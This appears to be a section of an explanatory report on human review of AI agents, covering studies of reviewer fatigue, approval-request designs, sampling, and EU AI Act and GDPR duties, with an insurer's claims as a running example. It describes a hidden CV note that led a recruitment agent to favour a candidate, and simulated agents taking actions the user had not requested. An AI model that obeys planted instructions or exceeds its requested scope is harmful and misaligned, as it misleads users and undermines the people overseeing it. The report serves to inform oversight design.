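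Human reviewers added very little to the automatic check, stopping only six commands that auto mode had allowed. Letting either one block a command would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

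Some people turn off approval requests when they get too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the request did not explain what the command would do to the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, so software should not treat it as permission for similar actions.

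People also struggle to notice when an agent is misleading them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 participants realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV led a recruitment agent to favour one candidate. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, although 75.3% had felt confident about recognising AI risks. Technical experts did worse than others in some tasks because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. A claims manager who reads only the claims agent's summary would be in a similar position.

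People also miss problems when no attacker is involved. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants worked on programming tasks with an agent whose output was correct, visibly broken or subtly wrong. Those who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others misread evidence of it.

Reviewers may get worse at their work the longer they use a system. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, revive an argument that Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983 about industrial automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are less prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them work that maintains their skills. Their position paper draws on other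 studies and does not test these remedies. In the insurer's case, a clerk who only approves agents' decisions might eventually forget to ask what 03/04 means.

### Giving reviewers better information

Better approval requests can help human reviewers. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's proposed actions, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions.

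| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

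Most of the improvement came from providing more information. Arranging that information around the consequence may have helped further, but the range of plausible values includes no effect. The arrangement did not help when the problem depended on a link across several steps, where each of the two fuller displays led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30. In ordinary work, far fewer than half of requests are unsafe, so reviewers may be less alert than these volunteers were.

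A short request for the wrist claim might read "Pay €612 for claim 4471". A better one would add that the account number comes from the invoice and does not match the hospital's verified account. The insurer can show this only if its record includes the cause. Li and colleagues found that effective warnings interrupt the user's work and make the problem easy to check. Other security warnings often increased trust in the agent, apparently because they made it seem open about its risks.

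### Every step, irreversible actions or samples

Yan compared three ways of controlling an agent in an experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. They all supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve each action, some relied on an automatic check, and some set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

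The rules gave the weakest protection. About 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead under them. Yan's comparisons imply that about 40% did when people had to approve every action, and 46% with the automatic check. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the agent's requests. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval. Being asked less often (10.9 times instead of 18) did not make people more careful.

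Unlike Anthropic's testers, participants in this study did at least as well as the automatic check. But the participants saw only 18 requests, so they had little time to tire, and the requests involved everyday actions rather than technical commands. Having people approve every step may therefore work for a short task but fail over a working day.

The insurer's choice also depends on staff time. Suppose it handles 400 claims a day, each with 20 steps and one payment:

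| What people review | Time per day | What they can stop | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, at 30 seconds each | 67 hours | A bad step anywhere in a claim | Bad steps late in a long session |
| Every payment, at 5 minutes each | 33 hours | A wrong payment | Earlier disclosures, and errors that the request does not show |
| One claim in fifty, at 30 minutes each | 4 hours | A wrong payment in the sample | Almost everything in the other 392 claims |

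Reviewing only irreversible actions gives people fewer decisions and more time for each. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise suggests stronger warnings or extra confirmation for actions that are difficult to undo. The insurer could narrow its review further to payments to new accounts. If these were a tenth of the total, reviewing them would take a little over three hours a day. The insurer would also have to count disclosures to other companies as irreversible.

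Sampling is much better at finding recurring faults than at stopping individual ones. If a fault affects 1% of claims, a reviewer who checks eight random claims a day has an 83% chance of seeing at least one case within 22 working days. If it affects one claim in 10,000, the chance is under 2%. Sampling also finds errors in claims that the monitor did not flag, which reviewers would never see if they responded only to alerts.

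The insurer can test its reviewers as Anthropic did, by adding a few fake requests with known faults and counting how many they stop. If they stop a smaller share later in the day, shorter shifts would probably help more than additional requests for approval.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring. Under Article 12, these systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor operation. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use the systems to retain the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Act lists the fields a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, so a company could lawfully keep a log for another kind of system that omits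 the cause of each message.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks barely address whether people can realistically meet these demands at each decision.

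These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, they would probably not cover the wrist claim, because the Act's list mentions private insurance only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover, not for handling travel claims.

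Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, is more relevant to the claimant. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A company can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for health data, such as the discharge letter. A fully automated decision based on it generally needs suitable safeguards and either the claimant's explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

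Article 22 can also apply to an earlier step in a chain. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an automated credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might still apply if an insurer has one company's agent assess a claim and another's send the refusal.

Adding a person who approves everything would not avoid it either. Guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018 require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider the relevant data. A clerk who approves each refusal after a few seconds, without opening the file, would probably not meet that standard.
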